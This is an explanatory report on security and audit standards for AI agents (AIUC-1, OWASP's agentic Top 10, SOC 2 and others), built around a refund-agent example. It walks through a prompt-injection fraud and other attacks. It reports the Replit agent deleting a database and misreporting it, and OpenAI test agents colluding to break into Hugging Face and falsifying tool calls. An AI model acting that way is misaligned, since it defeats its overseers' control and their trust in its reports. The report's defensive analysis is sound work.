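# Security and assurance standards for agentic AI systems

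## What is an AI agent, and what do standards, audits and certificates do?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal set by someone else. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and update databases. Because an agent acts through other programs, a failure can mean a wrong payment or a leaked record as well as a bad answer. Standards for agents list the safeguards a company should put around them, and some also specify how an outsider checks that those safeguards exist and work. Most of these standards date from 2025 and 2026, but they are based on much older auditing practice, in which ordinary words such as "scope" and "attestation" have exact meanings.

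### Chatbots, agents and agentic systems

A chatbot responds with text, while an AI agent can also take actions. If a customer reports a broken kettle, a chatbot can explain the returns policy, but an agent may be able to issue the refund. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of the security literature, says an attacker can get toxic text from a conversational model, but possibly control of the host computer from an agent. The difference in risk is real, although chatbots can do more harm than this comparison suggests, for example by misstating a customer's legal rights.

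There is no agreed definition of exactly what counts as an AI agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead lists features that agents commonly share, which are some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes the certifiable agent standard AIUC-1, gave a tighter definition in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. It defines an agent as a system that pursues "an externally specified goal" and can "select, sequence, and execute actions" with a degree of autonomy. A chatbot that can search the web probably counts as a modest agent under either description, so which actions a system can take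 matters more than whether it is called an agent.

An agentic system is one or more agents together with the models, prompts, memory, tools, permissions, human approvals and surroundings they rely on. IMDA uses the term more narrowly, for the software alone, while AIUC includes the people who oversee it. AIUC's definition suits an audit better, because a careless approver can make a system unsafe even if its software is good. Testing the model alone is also not enough, because two companies can build on the same model and give it very different powers. AIUC argues that assessing the model cannot establish whether either company has its own deployment under control.

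### A refund agent, step by step

Take a retailer whose agent reads customer messages, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $200 on its own. The system has these parts:

- a model, in this case a large language model that the retailer rents from an AI company;
- a prompt, the standing instructions that set out the returns policy and when to hand a case to a person;
- two tools, one that searches the order database and one that asks the payment service to send a refund;
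- credentials, the digital keys with which the agent logs in to the database and the payment service;
- a human approver on the support team, who accepts or rejects any refund above $200.

A customer writes that a $45 kettle arrived cracked. The agent's software combines this message with the prompt and a description of the two tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model cannot query the database directly, so it produces a short piece of structured text that names the order-search tool and the order number. This text is a tool call, which is a request for another program to do something. Ordinary code around the model runs the search with the agent's credentials and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then produces a second tool call, for a refund of $45 on that order. The payment service sends the money or refuses, and the model writes a reply to the customer.

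Mostafavi writes the model's part in this loop as a probability:

a_t ~ P(a_t | H_{t−1}, o_{t−1}; θ)

The agent samples its action at step t (a_t) from a probability distribution that depends on the history (H), the latest observation (o, here the result of the order search) and the model's trained parameters (θ). It may respond differently to two customers who word the same complaint differently, or to one customer who asks twice, so one correct refund is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

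Many agents also have memory, which is information that the system stores and feeds back to the model later. The refund agent might keep a note that a customer has already received a replacement kettle. This prevents the agent from compensating the customer twice, but if the note is wrong, it keeps distorting decisions until someone removes it.

Permissions determine what the agent can do with its credentials. The order database might let the agent read records but not alter them, and the payment service might let it refund a past purchase but not send money to a new account. IMDA calls this range of possible actions the action-space, and distinguishes it from autonomy, the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to reach the goal. Autonomy depends on how detailed the instructions are and how closely people are involved. IMDA's scale runs from a person approving every action to the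 agent working alone, with people only able to audit it afterwards. Between these, the agent stops for approval at critical steps, and IMDA's examples include a payment above a set amount. The retailer's agent works alone below its $200 limit and waits for a person above it, so its place on the scale depends on the amount. Raising the limit to $2,000 would give the agent far more autonomy without changing the model.

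The $200 limit is more secure in the payment service than in the prompt. If the retailer writes it into the prompt, the model receives it as text, in the same form as the customer's message. Mostafavi considers this the root of the security problem, because an agent receives both data and commands in natural language. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text in what the model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. A limit inside the payment service applies regardless of what the model produces, but it checks only the size of each refund, so ten refunds of $199 would all pass.

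Agents commonly send these requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting agents to tools and data that saves developers from writing new code for every pairing. A program that offers tools over MCP, called a server, supplies a list of them, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The agent's software shows the list to the model and passes the model's tool calls back to the server. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. At that point the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2025) counted 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of its developer kits. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes the July 2026 release as the largest update since launch,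 with stronger checks on who is making a request (authentication). An agent can still make a bad refund through a valid MCP request, so the retailer has to decide which tools to offer and within what limits.

Together, these decisions make up the operating envelope, which is the set of tasks, data, tools, limits and approvals within which an agent is authorised to work. The refund agent's envelope might allow it to refund only this retailer's own orders, only to the original payment card and using only the two listed tools, and require approval for refunds above $200. If the envelope is written down, an auditor can compare the agent's behaviour with it.

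### From a risk to an auditor's conclusion

A control is a safeguard or procedure that an auditor can check is in place and working. For example, "The payment service rejects any refund above $200 that lacks an approval code" is a control because someone can inspect the setting and then try to break it, whereas "The agent will treat customers fairly" is an aspiration.

AIUC gives a hypothetical case similar to the retailer's. The risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The company uses that risk to set a control objective, which is a statement of what the safeguards must achieve. In this case, the agent must call only tools on an approved list and stay within the powers and payment limits that the company has given it for the task. The company then puts controls in place to meet that objective, such as a list of permitted tools, a cap on amounts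 and a record of every tool call. In AIUC's example, human approval of sensitive actions is a supplement that a company may select.

Each control should leave evidence. For the refund cap, the evidence might be the payment service's configuration and several months of logs in which no unapproved refund exceeds $200. A policy document that mentions a cap is much weaker evidence, since it shows only what somebody intended. Independent tests add another kind of evidence, in which a tester poses as a customer, asks for a $201 refund, a refund on a stranger's order, or another customer's address, and records what the agent does.

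The auditor weighs all this against criteria that were in place before the work began. The formal vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines testing as determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure. An audit is broader, because the auditor gathers relevant information and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the thing under audit meets stated requirements. Auditors commonly judge separately whether a control has a suitable design, meaning that it would do its job if it ran as planned, and whether it operated effectively over a period. A cap that an engineer switched on the day before the audit could pass a check on design but have no operating history.

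In AIUC's example, the company that deploys the agent, not the auditor, must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and decide whether the agent should run. Even a careful audit can't make up for a risk that nobody identified at the start. If nobody thought of repeated small refunds as a risk, every control on the list may pass while the company loses money to them.

### Threat lists, guidance, standards and law

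The documents that companies cite when they call an agent secure differ greatly in how much they require. A threat list describes what can go wrong. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a well-known one for agentic applications. The retailer can use it as a reminder to consider prompt injection, but can't comply with it because it lists attacks, not requirements.

Voluntary guidance recommends ways to address the threats. Examples are IMDA's framework and the guidelines planned under the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). IMDA calls its framework a living document and revised it in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. Companies decide how closely to follow such guidance, and no outside examiner checks their compliance.

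A certifiable standard has requirements specific enough for an outsider to judge whether they are met, and a scheme that specifies who checks them and how. AIUC-1 is a certifiable standard for agentic systems. ISO/IEC 42001 is also certifiable, but it is a management system standard, which covers how an organisation sets policy, assesses risk and improves, rather than how one product behaves.

Laws bind a company whether or not it agrees to them, unlike voluntary standards. Writers on AI security often blur this distinction. Mostafavi, for example, groups the European Union's AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as "international AI regulations", though only the AI Act is a law. A contract can still turn a voluntary standard into an obligation. If a large customer refuses to buy without a certificate, the retailer's supplier has little choice but to get one.

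### Certification, attestation and accreditation

Who makes a statement of conformity matters as much as its content. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a retailer that vouches for its own agent issues a declaration. Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a defined organisation or system meets stated requirements. The third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user of the product. ISO/IEC adds that such a statement does not by itself carry a contractual or legal guarantee. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to outside bodies, so a company that claims to be "certified by ISO" is at least using the wrong wording.

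"Attestation" is more confusing because two professions use it differently. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it covers every statement that something meets requirements, including certificates. For accountants, and for most people who buy business software, it means an accountant's reported opinion on a company's claims about its controls. The usual example is SOC 2, in which licensed accountants examine a service provider's controls. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement on health benefit plan cybersecurity hosted on the US Department of Labor's website, lists the contents of the fuller "type 2" report: a description of the system, management's written assertion that the controls were suitably designed and worked throughout the period, and the auditor's opinion on those claims, with the tests and their results. The accountants'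 sense is more useful for agents because it distinguishes a SOC 2 report from a certificate. The report shows which tests the auditor ran and where a control failed, but only readers who already know the system well enough may rely on it.

Accreditation is recognition by a higher body that an auditor or certifier is competent. For example, ANAB, a US accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024. It accredited the accounting firm Sensiba the following May, so Sensiba can now certify other companies against that standard. Sensiba also holds a provisional accreditation as an auditor under AIUC-1, a separate scheme in which AIUC-accredited auditors assess the controls while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Accreditation is a good sign, but ISO notes that it is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable.

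Each of these statements has a scope, which is the exact set of agents, versions, tools, data and period that the audit covers. Headlines tend to omit it. In August 2026 KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to achieve AIUC-1 certification. The certificate concerns aIQ Capture, one platform that KPMG developed, and supports no conclusion about the firm's other agents. Similarly, a certificate for the retailer's refund agent with two tools would not show how the agent behaves after an engineer adds a third, such as one that changes delivery addresses. Adding that tool would be a material change, meaning one large enough that earlier test or audit results may no longer hold.

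Scope also limits what a buyer can conclude from a supplier's certificate. If the retailer bought its agent from a software company that holds a certificate, the company's auditor may never have seen the retailer's refund cap, database permissions or approver. AIUC argues to financial regulators that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a particular deployment is safe to run. The argument holds, though it partly serves AIUC, which discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance.

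### The main documents

The table covers the documents that matter most for the refund agent. One of them, SOC 2, may change soon. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' body responsible for SOC 2, has proposed new criteria that mention prompt manipulation and model monitoring. They would apply from the end of 2027.

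| Document | Publisher | Applies to | Certificate available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | An identified agentic system | Yes, from AIUC |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | An organisation's management of AI | Yes, from outside certification bodies |
| SOC 2 | AICPA | Controls over a service provider's system | No; an accountant issues an attestation report |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | IMDA | Organisations that deploy agents | No; voluntary guidance |
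| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST | Developers of agent standards and protocols | No; voluntary guidelines and research |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Organisations that build or use AI | No; voluntary guidance |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Teams that build or secure agents | No; a threat list |
| AI Act | European Union | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | Not a voluntary scheme; the law requires conformity assessment for certain high-risk systems |

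## Which security failures must a standard for agents address?

Agents have the same security problems as ordinary software, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers, which older standards cover. They also have two problems of their own. First, the model reads instructions and untrusted text through the same channel, so an outsider who can add text to its input may be able to steer it. Second, the agent's software carries out the model's requests with real credentials, even when an outsider has steered the model or the model is mistaken.

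### Why a model can't reliably separate orders from data

Ordinary software is built to keep data separate from commands. Mostafavi lists several mechanisms for this, including memory protections that stop a computer from running data as code, and database interfaces that take a command and its values separately. Suppose the retailer's website has a box for an order number. The website sends the database a fixed query with a gap in it, and the customer's text can only fill the gap. If a customer types a command to delete every order, the database searches for an order with that text as its number and finds nothing.

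Nothing in a language model's input reliably marks some text as commands and other text as data. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, which covers a 2026 OWASP report, explains that the model receives the system prompt, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one stream of tokens (word fragments). Developers can label retrieved text and train the model to give it less authority. These measures make attacks fail more often, but an attacker can keep rewording an attack until it works.

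The agent's permissions let an attacker use this weakness to cause a loss. The payment service checks that a request carries the agent's credentials, but it can't check who prompted the request. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it holds authority that the attacker lacks and uses it on the attacker's behalf.

### One injection through the refund agent

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types instructions to the agent, and indirect when the instructions are in something the agent reads later, such as a web page, an email or a database record. For example, an attacker might want to keep a $190 pair of headphones for free. The retailer may filter chat messages, so the attacker hides the instructions in the order.

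1. The attacker buys the headphones and fills the gift-message field with text that looks like an internal instruction to refund the order. A filter on the order form could reject it, though filters miss wordings that nobody anticipated.
2. A week later the attacker asks the agent a harmless question about the order. The order search returns the full record, gift message included. If the search tool returned only the fields the agent needs, the attack would end here, because the model can't follow text that it never receives.
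3. The model reads the record. Its training, or a label that marks the message as customer text, may lead it to ignore the instruction. This is the least predictable of the safeguards.
4. The model produces a tool call for a $190 refund. Ordinary code can check the call before running it, for example by refusing any refund for which the warehouse has not scanned a returned parcel.
5. The payment service receives the request. Its $200 cap does nothing, because the attacker chose a cheaper item, and no human approver sees the refund for the same reason. A limit on refunds per customer would stop repeats.
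6. The money goes out. Monitoring can still flag a refund with no matching return, and a good log lets staff trace it to the gift message and search for other orders with similar text.

The safeguards at steps 2 and 4 are the strongest because they don't depend on the model's judgement. The retailer can't use the step 2 safeguard everywhere because the agent has to read customers' complaints in full. A standard therefore needs to require safeguards at several points, including at least one outside the model.

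Help Net Security describes two rules of thumb for spotting dangerous designs. The researcher Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta", because one injected prompt can then make the agent leak the data. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" lets an agent have any two of these without human approval, but not all three. The refund agent has all three: the order database, customers' messages and its replies. Under Meta's rule, the retailer should not let it run unsupervised even for small refunds. Restricting its database access to the logged-in customer's orders would remove most of the danger of a leak. It would not have prevented the headphones fraud, which needed only untrusted text and a payment tool.

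### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP (2025) worked with more than 100 industry experts to list the ten most critical agent risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10 after its Agentic Security Initiative. In the launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) tie most of the risks to known cases and write that none of this is theoretical. That is fair, but several of the cases, including EchoLeak and the AutoGPT attack described below, are demonstrations by security researchers, which show that an attack works but not how often criminals use it.

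ASI01 is agent goal hijack, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve. The headphones fraud is an example. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes another, a variant of the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker emails hidden instructions to someone in a company. When that person later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot gathers earlier emails and attachments and sends them to the attacker. The victim never clicks anything, and Copilot uses the victim's own permissions, so an ordinary access check finds nothing wrong. OWASP recommends treating all natural-language input as untrusted and checking what the user intended before any high-impact action, according to Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, whose author sat on the list's review board.

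ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation, covers cases where an agent stays within its permissions but uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a tool that accepts plain-language requests to clear out old items. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat current records as old, so it deletes them and then emails a summary containing the affected data to an outsider. OWASP's remedies include approval for individual actions and "least agency". Least agency extends the older principle of least privilege, which limits what the agent's credentials can do, by also limiting how much the agent decides for itself. The retailer applies least privilege when it stops the agent from paying new accounts, and least agency when it requires approval above $200.

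ASI03, identity and privilege abuse, covers agents that act with more authority than they should have for the task. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant with a powerful GitHub access token leaks it to a less trusted agent when handing over a task. An attacker then gets the second agent to make a private code repository public. The refund agent could fail more simply, without any injection. If its credentials open every order in the database, a customer who types in someone else's order number may receive that person's address. OWASP recommends permissions that cover one task, expire afterwards and are checked again at each action.

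The address leak also shows that the categories overlap. One auditor might call it privilege abuse, while another might call it tool misuse because the database permitted the search. Having a control that covers the case matters more than which label it gets.

The next six risks are below, with Sotiropoulos's examples.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or prompt is malicious, or an attacker tampers with it | A GitHub tool returns text that suggests further actions, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials |
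| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | AutoGPT, an early agent, reads an attacker's web page and runs a script from it |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False information enters the agent's memory and distorts later tasks | Text planted in the memory of Google's Gemini affects its answers weeks later |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from one another | A fake agent copies a real one's description and receives its messages |
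| ASI08 Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | A security agent raises a false alarm, and other agents shut down healthy systems |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing | A finance worker approves a fraudulent payment after an assistant reports that it meets policy |

These failures don't apply equally to every agent. The retailer's agent works alone, so ASI07 and ASI08 hardly matter until the retailer connects it to another agent, such as one for the warehouse. ASI09 already matters. If the support worker who approves large refunds sees only the agent's summary, an attacker who has fooled the agent has probably fooled the worker too.

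Supply chain attacks have become a practical problem. Help Net Security reports that the publisher of postmark-mcp, a tool package for agents, released fifteen clean versions before adding a line of code that secretly sent data out. In March 2026, an attacker's version of LiteLLM, a component of many agent frameworks, was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available. A one-off review of either package would have found nothing if it took place before the malicious version was released.

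ASI10, rogue agents, covers agents that depart from their intended purpose and act harmfully, sometimes while appearing to work normally. OWASP's definition, as Resilient Cyber gives it, refers to "malicious or compromised" agents, which suggests that an attacker is usually involved, but the best-known case had none. In 2025 a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. It then invented thousands of records and falsely reported that the data was unrecoverable. Help Net Security says OWASP uses the case to argue that separate teams can no longer handle safety and security, because an attacker could have exploited the same permissions through prompt injection. For the refund agent, one control, such as the check for a returned parcel, can therefore serve both safety and security.

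### How MITRE ATLAS and MAESTRO differ from the list

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, sorts attackers' actions by tactic, meaning the immediate aim of each action, whereas OWASP's list sorts problems by type. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) describes tactics that run from reconnaissance and initial access, through stealing credentials and gaining higher permissions, to taking data out (exfiltration) and doing damage (impact). Security staff can use ATLAS to reconstruct an attack or to plan a test that imitates one. In the headphones fraud, the planted message belongs near the start of this sequence and the lost money at the end. OWASP would classify the fraud mainly under ASI01.

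ATLAS fits accidents less well. The security company Trend Micro pointed out in 2024 that accidental harm from AI often stems from a weakness in the system rather than an attack technique in the catalogue. Attack stages such as reconnaissance don't apply when an agent misreads the returns policy and refunds hundreds of customers by mistake.

MAESTRO is a method for identifying the threats to a particular system. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published it in February 2025. A team divides its system into seven layers: the model, the data, the agent framework, the infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of users and other agents. The team looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross layers, and ranks them by likelihood and damage before choosing safeguards. For the retailer, the gift message is a weakness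 in the data layer that causes a loss through a payment tool, and a team that examined each layer alone could miss the link.

MAESTRO's results depend on who applies it, so two teams could identify different threats to the same refund agent, whereas everyone who consults the OWASP list starts from the same ten. The two work well together because a team can check its own threats against the OWASP list to find any it missed.

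Companies often cite frameworks like these as evidence of coverage. Arora and Hastings validate a set of safeguards by matching its layers to ATLAS tactics. The matching shows that someone considered each tactic, but it doesn't test whether any safeguard would stop an attack.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest case of agents exceeding their authority without an outside attacker came from OpenAI's tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit software flaws to retrieve a piece of data. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but many of them found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

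OpenAI gave three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, access for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents joined an attack. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

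The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score. Many had impossible tasks, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. The agents already knew how to produce the flags, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, but it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how they had obtained the flags.

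According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent's reasoning, which OpenAI published, includes the words "This is arguably unauthorized." They went ahead because they thought it would help the group. OpenAI also found that agents took on goals from one another. When one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

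The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, although OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. An OpenAI team had noticed signs of the message board in late May, but the alert that led to the full investigation came only on July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

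The figures are approximate because Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and because their data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, and the two sides agreed not to cover how well its safeguards worked. The researchers accepted no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. The main finding doesn't depend on exact numbers, and OpenAI accepts that its agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

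OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and asked the models to hack software, and the agents that drove the incident used an unusually large amount of reasoning. Customer-service agents work under very different conditions, so the incident is weak evidence of how often they would break their limits. But it shows that a standard can't treat hostile input as the only cause of harmful actions. A test that measures how agents respond to planted malicious text would have missed this failure, because nobody planted any.

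Limits enforced outside the model help against both causes, provided the agent itself can't bypass them. A standard should also cover the task the agent is given. OpenAI names persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of the causes, and the retailer could create a mild version of this by telling its agent to resolve every complaint without letting it hand cases to a person. Records also need protection, because if an agent can alter its own log, an auditor can't rely on it to show that the agent stayed within its authority. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained tool calls the agents had falsified, all on a small scale.

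### From a threat to a requirement

A company can agree with all ten OWASP risks without changing its systems. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) complain that current frameworks state what to verify but not how, and observe that "OWASP names risks". Naming risks is enough for a threat list, but a requirement also has to state what must be true of the system.

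Tuan and Sanyal show what this could look like by defining an agent's operating envelope formally. They record a run of the agent as a series of states s_i and actions a_i. The run complies if, at every step i:

a_i ∈ Π, domain(s_i) ⊆ Σ, φ(s_i) holds for every φ in Φ, and γ(s_i, a_i) holds for every γ in Γ

Π is the set of permitted actions, Σ the subject areas in which the agent may work, Φ the safety properties that must always hold, and Γ the rules, such as legal ones, that limit its decisions. A fifth part of the envelope sets the agent's level of autonomy. For the refund agent, Π might contain only order searches and refunds, and Φ might include the property that total refunds on an order never exceed its price. An auditor could check the log for violations of either. But the headphones fraud would still satisfy the definition unless someone had thought to add that a refund needs a returned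 parcel.

A standard can also turn a threat into a testable requirement without mathematics. For example, it can address tool misuse by requiring that the payment service reject any refund that has no matching return, and that the company test this every quarter. An auditor can then attempt such a refund and ask for the last four test results.

Testing a safeguard matters because it can exist and still fail. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let attackers run harmful code through commands on its approved list. The list made the attack easier because Cursor ran those commands without asking for approval. An auditor who checked only that the list existed would have passed Cursor.

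A standard with checkable requirements may also omit some threats. OWASP has published a crosswalk, a table that matches its ten risks to AIUC-1's requirements in both directions. The crosswalk lists eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, particularly for agents' identities and for containing agents while they run.

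## What does the AIUC-1 standard require of an agent?

AIUC-1 consists of 51 requirements in six domains, and an auditor checks a single agent against them. AIUC attached the full text of the July 15, 2026 release to its submission to the Financial Stability Board. An online registry also lists the evidence a company must produce for each requirement.

### Requirements, "shoulds" and "mays"

Every requirement has a code, such as D003, in which the letter stands for the domain. D003 requires safeguards that keep tool calls from carrying out unauthorised actions, reaching restricted information or making decisions beyond their intended scope. Each requirement lists controls, some as "shoulds" and some as "mays". The three "shoulds" in D003 are to authorise and validate tool calls, to limit their rate and value, and to log them. Its two "mays" are human approval of sensitive operations and a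 periodic review of how the agent uses its tools. Evidence items add a number to the requirement's code, so D003.2 is the proof that the limits exist.

In AIUC-1, "should" describes the core of what the auditor looks for, while "may" describes a supplemental control that the company can select or leave out. This makes AIUC-1's "should" closer to "shall" in ISO standards, where "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a page from myctrl.tools' online catalogue of controls, reproduces the registry entry for requirement D004. The requirement is mandatory, its evidence is labelled "core", and the company has to renew that evidence every three months.

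Whole requirements can also be optional. In its submission, AIUC treats at least five of the 51 as optional: flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007), monitoring by risk category (C008), real-time feedback and intervention (C009), a quality management system (E013) and transparency documents (E017). Their "shoulds" matter only to a company that selects the requirement. Other requirements depend on what the agent can do. B010 covers the security of code that an agent writes, so it presumably doesn't apply to the refund agent, which writes none.

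Most controls list techniques after the words "For example", so a company can replace them with others that do the same job. The controls on outside testing mostly use "Including" instead, so quarterly tests and records of the testers' independence read as part of the control.

### The six domains

| Domain | Requirements | Main subjects | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Use of customer data, the agent's access to it, leaks of personal data, trade secrets and credentials | One customer can't obtain another's address |
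| B. Security | 10 | Attack tests, input filters, unauthorised actions, access rights, interfaces, generated code | Filters look for messages that try to trigger a refund |
| C. Safety | 12 | A list of risks, tests before release, harmful or off-topic output, monitoring | The agent declines to give medical advice about a heating pad |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Invented answers (hallucinations) and unsafe tool calls | The agent doesn't make up a returns policy or exceed its refund limit |
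| E. Accountability | 15 | Plans for failures, approval of changes, suppliers, logs, legal compliance, telling people that they are dealing with AI | A named manager approves a new prompt |
| F. Society | 2 | Misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The retailer keeps the model developer's test results on file |

The number of requirements in a domain is a poor guide to its importance. Accountability has the most, but many of them call for documents, such as a record of where the company processes data (E011) or an acceptable use policy (E010). Aguardic, which sells compliance software, advises companies to separate the requirements that automated controls can enforce from those that concern only documents and processes. Reliability has only four requirements, but two of them, D003 and D004, matter more than any others to an agent that pays out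 money. The safety domain mostly covers what the agent says, such as offensive, biased or political remarks, and much of it would apply equally well to a chatbot.

Six requirements call for tests at least every three months, covering adversarial attacks (B001), harmful output (C010), off-topic output (C011), further risks that the company has identified (C012), hallucinations (D002) and tool calls (D004). Most of these tests are scoped using the risk taxonomy, a graded list of risks that the company itself writes under C001. If the retailer's list omits refunds for parcels that were never sent back, even a careful tester may never try one. The standard recommends aligning the list with outside frameworks, which helps with general threats such as prompt injection but not with the details of a returns policy.

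### Limits on what the agent can reach

A003 requires limits on the agent's access to data, based on the task, the user's role, the agent's role and the context. The only measure it lists as a "should" is configuring those limits, for example by giving the agent only information relevant to the task. An order search restricted to the logged-in customer's orders would meet this. A strict reading would also require keeping the gift message from the model, because a refund hardly ever depends on it. But the text doesn't specify how finely a company has to divide its data, so an auditor could reasonably accept the whole order record as relevant.

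A003 lists two optional measures, marked "may". The first is to give each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and to publish an "agent card" that declares its tools and permissions. The second is an architecture that gives an agent permissions for a single subtask, so that it doesn't silently inherit the broader permissions of the agent that called it. OWASP considers such narrow permissions a main remedy for identity and privilege abuse, but AIUC-1 doesn't require them.

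B006 covers unauthorised actions. Under it, the company should restrict the agent to approved services, programming interfaces and MCP servers, and should set up monitoring that raises an alert when the agent tries to go beyond them. B006 and D003 apply limits at different levels. A network rule that lets the agent's software contact only the order database and the payment service belongs under B006, while a rule that no refund can exceed the price of the order belongs under D003. The network rule is valuable because it works even when an attacker fully controls what the model writes. If the model tries to send customer records to an outside website, the connection fails.

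The single "may" under B006 bundles several safeguards:

- a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment with restricted access to files, networks and credentials, for code that the agent runs and for the company's own MCP servers;
- monitoring of MCP tool definitions for unauthorised changes after the company has approved them;
- a check of each tool call against the company's policy before it runs;
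- scans of the agent's configuration files for planted instructions.

Monitoring tool definitions only partly protects against supply chain attacks. It would catch a supplier who rewrites a tool's description to include instructions for the model. It could easily miss a case like postmark-mcp, whose publisher added a hidden line of code, because a tool's code can change without its description changing. B006 oddly leaves the check before each call optional. A company that skips it will probably have to build it anyway, because the first "should" under D003 requires the company to authorise and validate tool calls.

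B008 covers the deployment environment, including the interfaces through which models, tools and agents connect. Under B008, a company should authenticate every caller and encrypt data in transit. Examples include mutual authentication between agents and, for MCP connections, OAuth tokens, which are temporary digital passes with limited powers. For the retailer, this prevents a stranger from sending requests straight to the refund tool or reading customers' data in transit. It doesn't address the confused deputy problem, because the fraudulent headphones refund would reach the payment service over an encrypted connection with genuine credentials.

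One of the "mays" under B008 comes closer to addressing that problem. The developer may check the inputs and outputs of MCP tools against a schema (a fixed description of the permitted fields) and strip out dangerous content. A schema for the order search could have no field for gift messages.

### The refund agent under D003 and D004

AIUC assigns five evidence items to the risk in its hypothetical case of an unauthorised refund. The table shows how they apply to the retailer, with safeguards it might choose.

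| Item | Status | Possible safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| D003.1 Authorisation and validation | Should | Only the two tools are available; a refund must match an order, go to the original card and not exceed the price paid | Settings for the tool list and the checks |
| D003.2 Limits | Should | $200 per refund, and two refunds per customer each month | Payment service settings |
| D003.3 Tool-call records | Should | The system logs every call and alerts staff to rejected ones | Samples of the log |
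| D003.4 Human approval | May | A support worker decides on refunds above $200 | The approval procedure and its records |
| D004.1 Outside test | Should | A tester attempts forbidden refunds every quarter | The test report, with fixes and deadlines |

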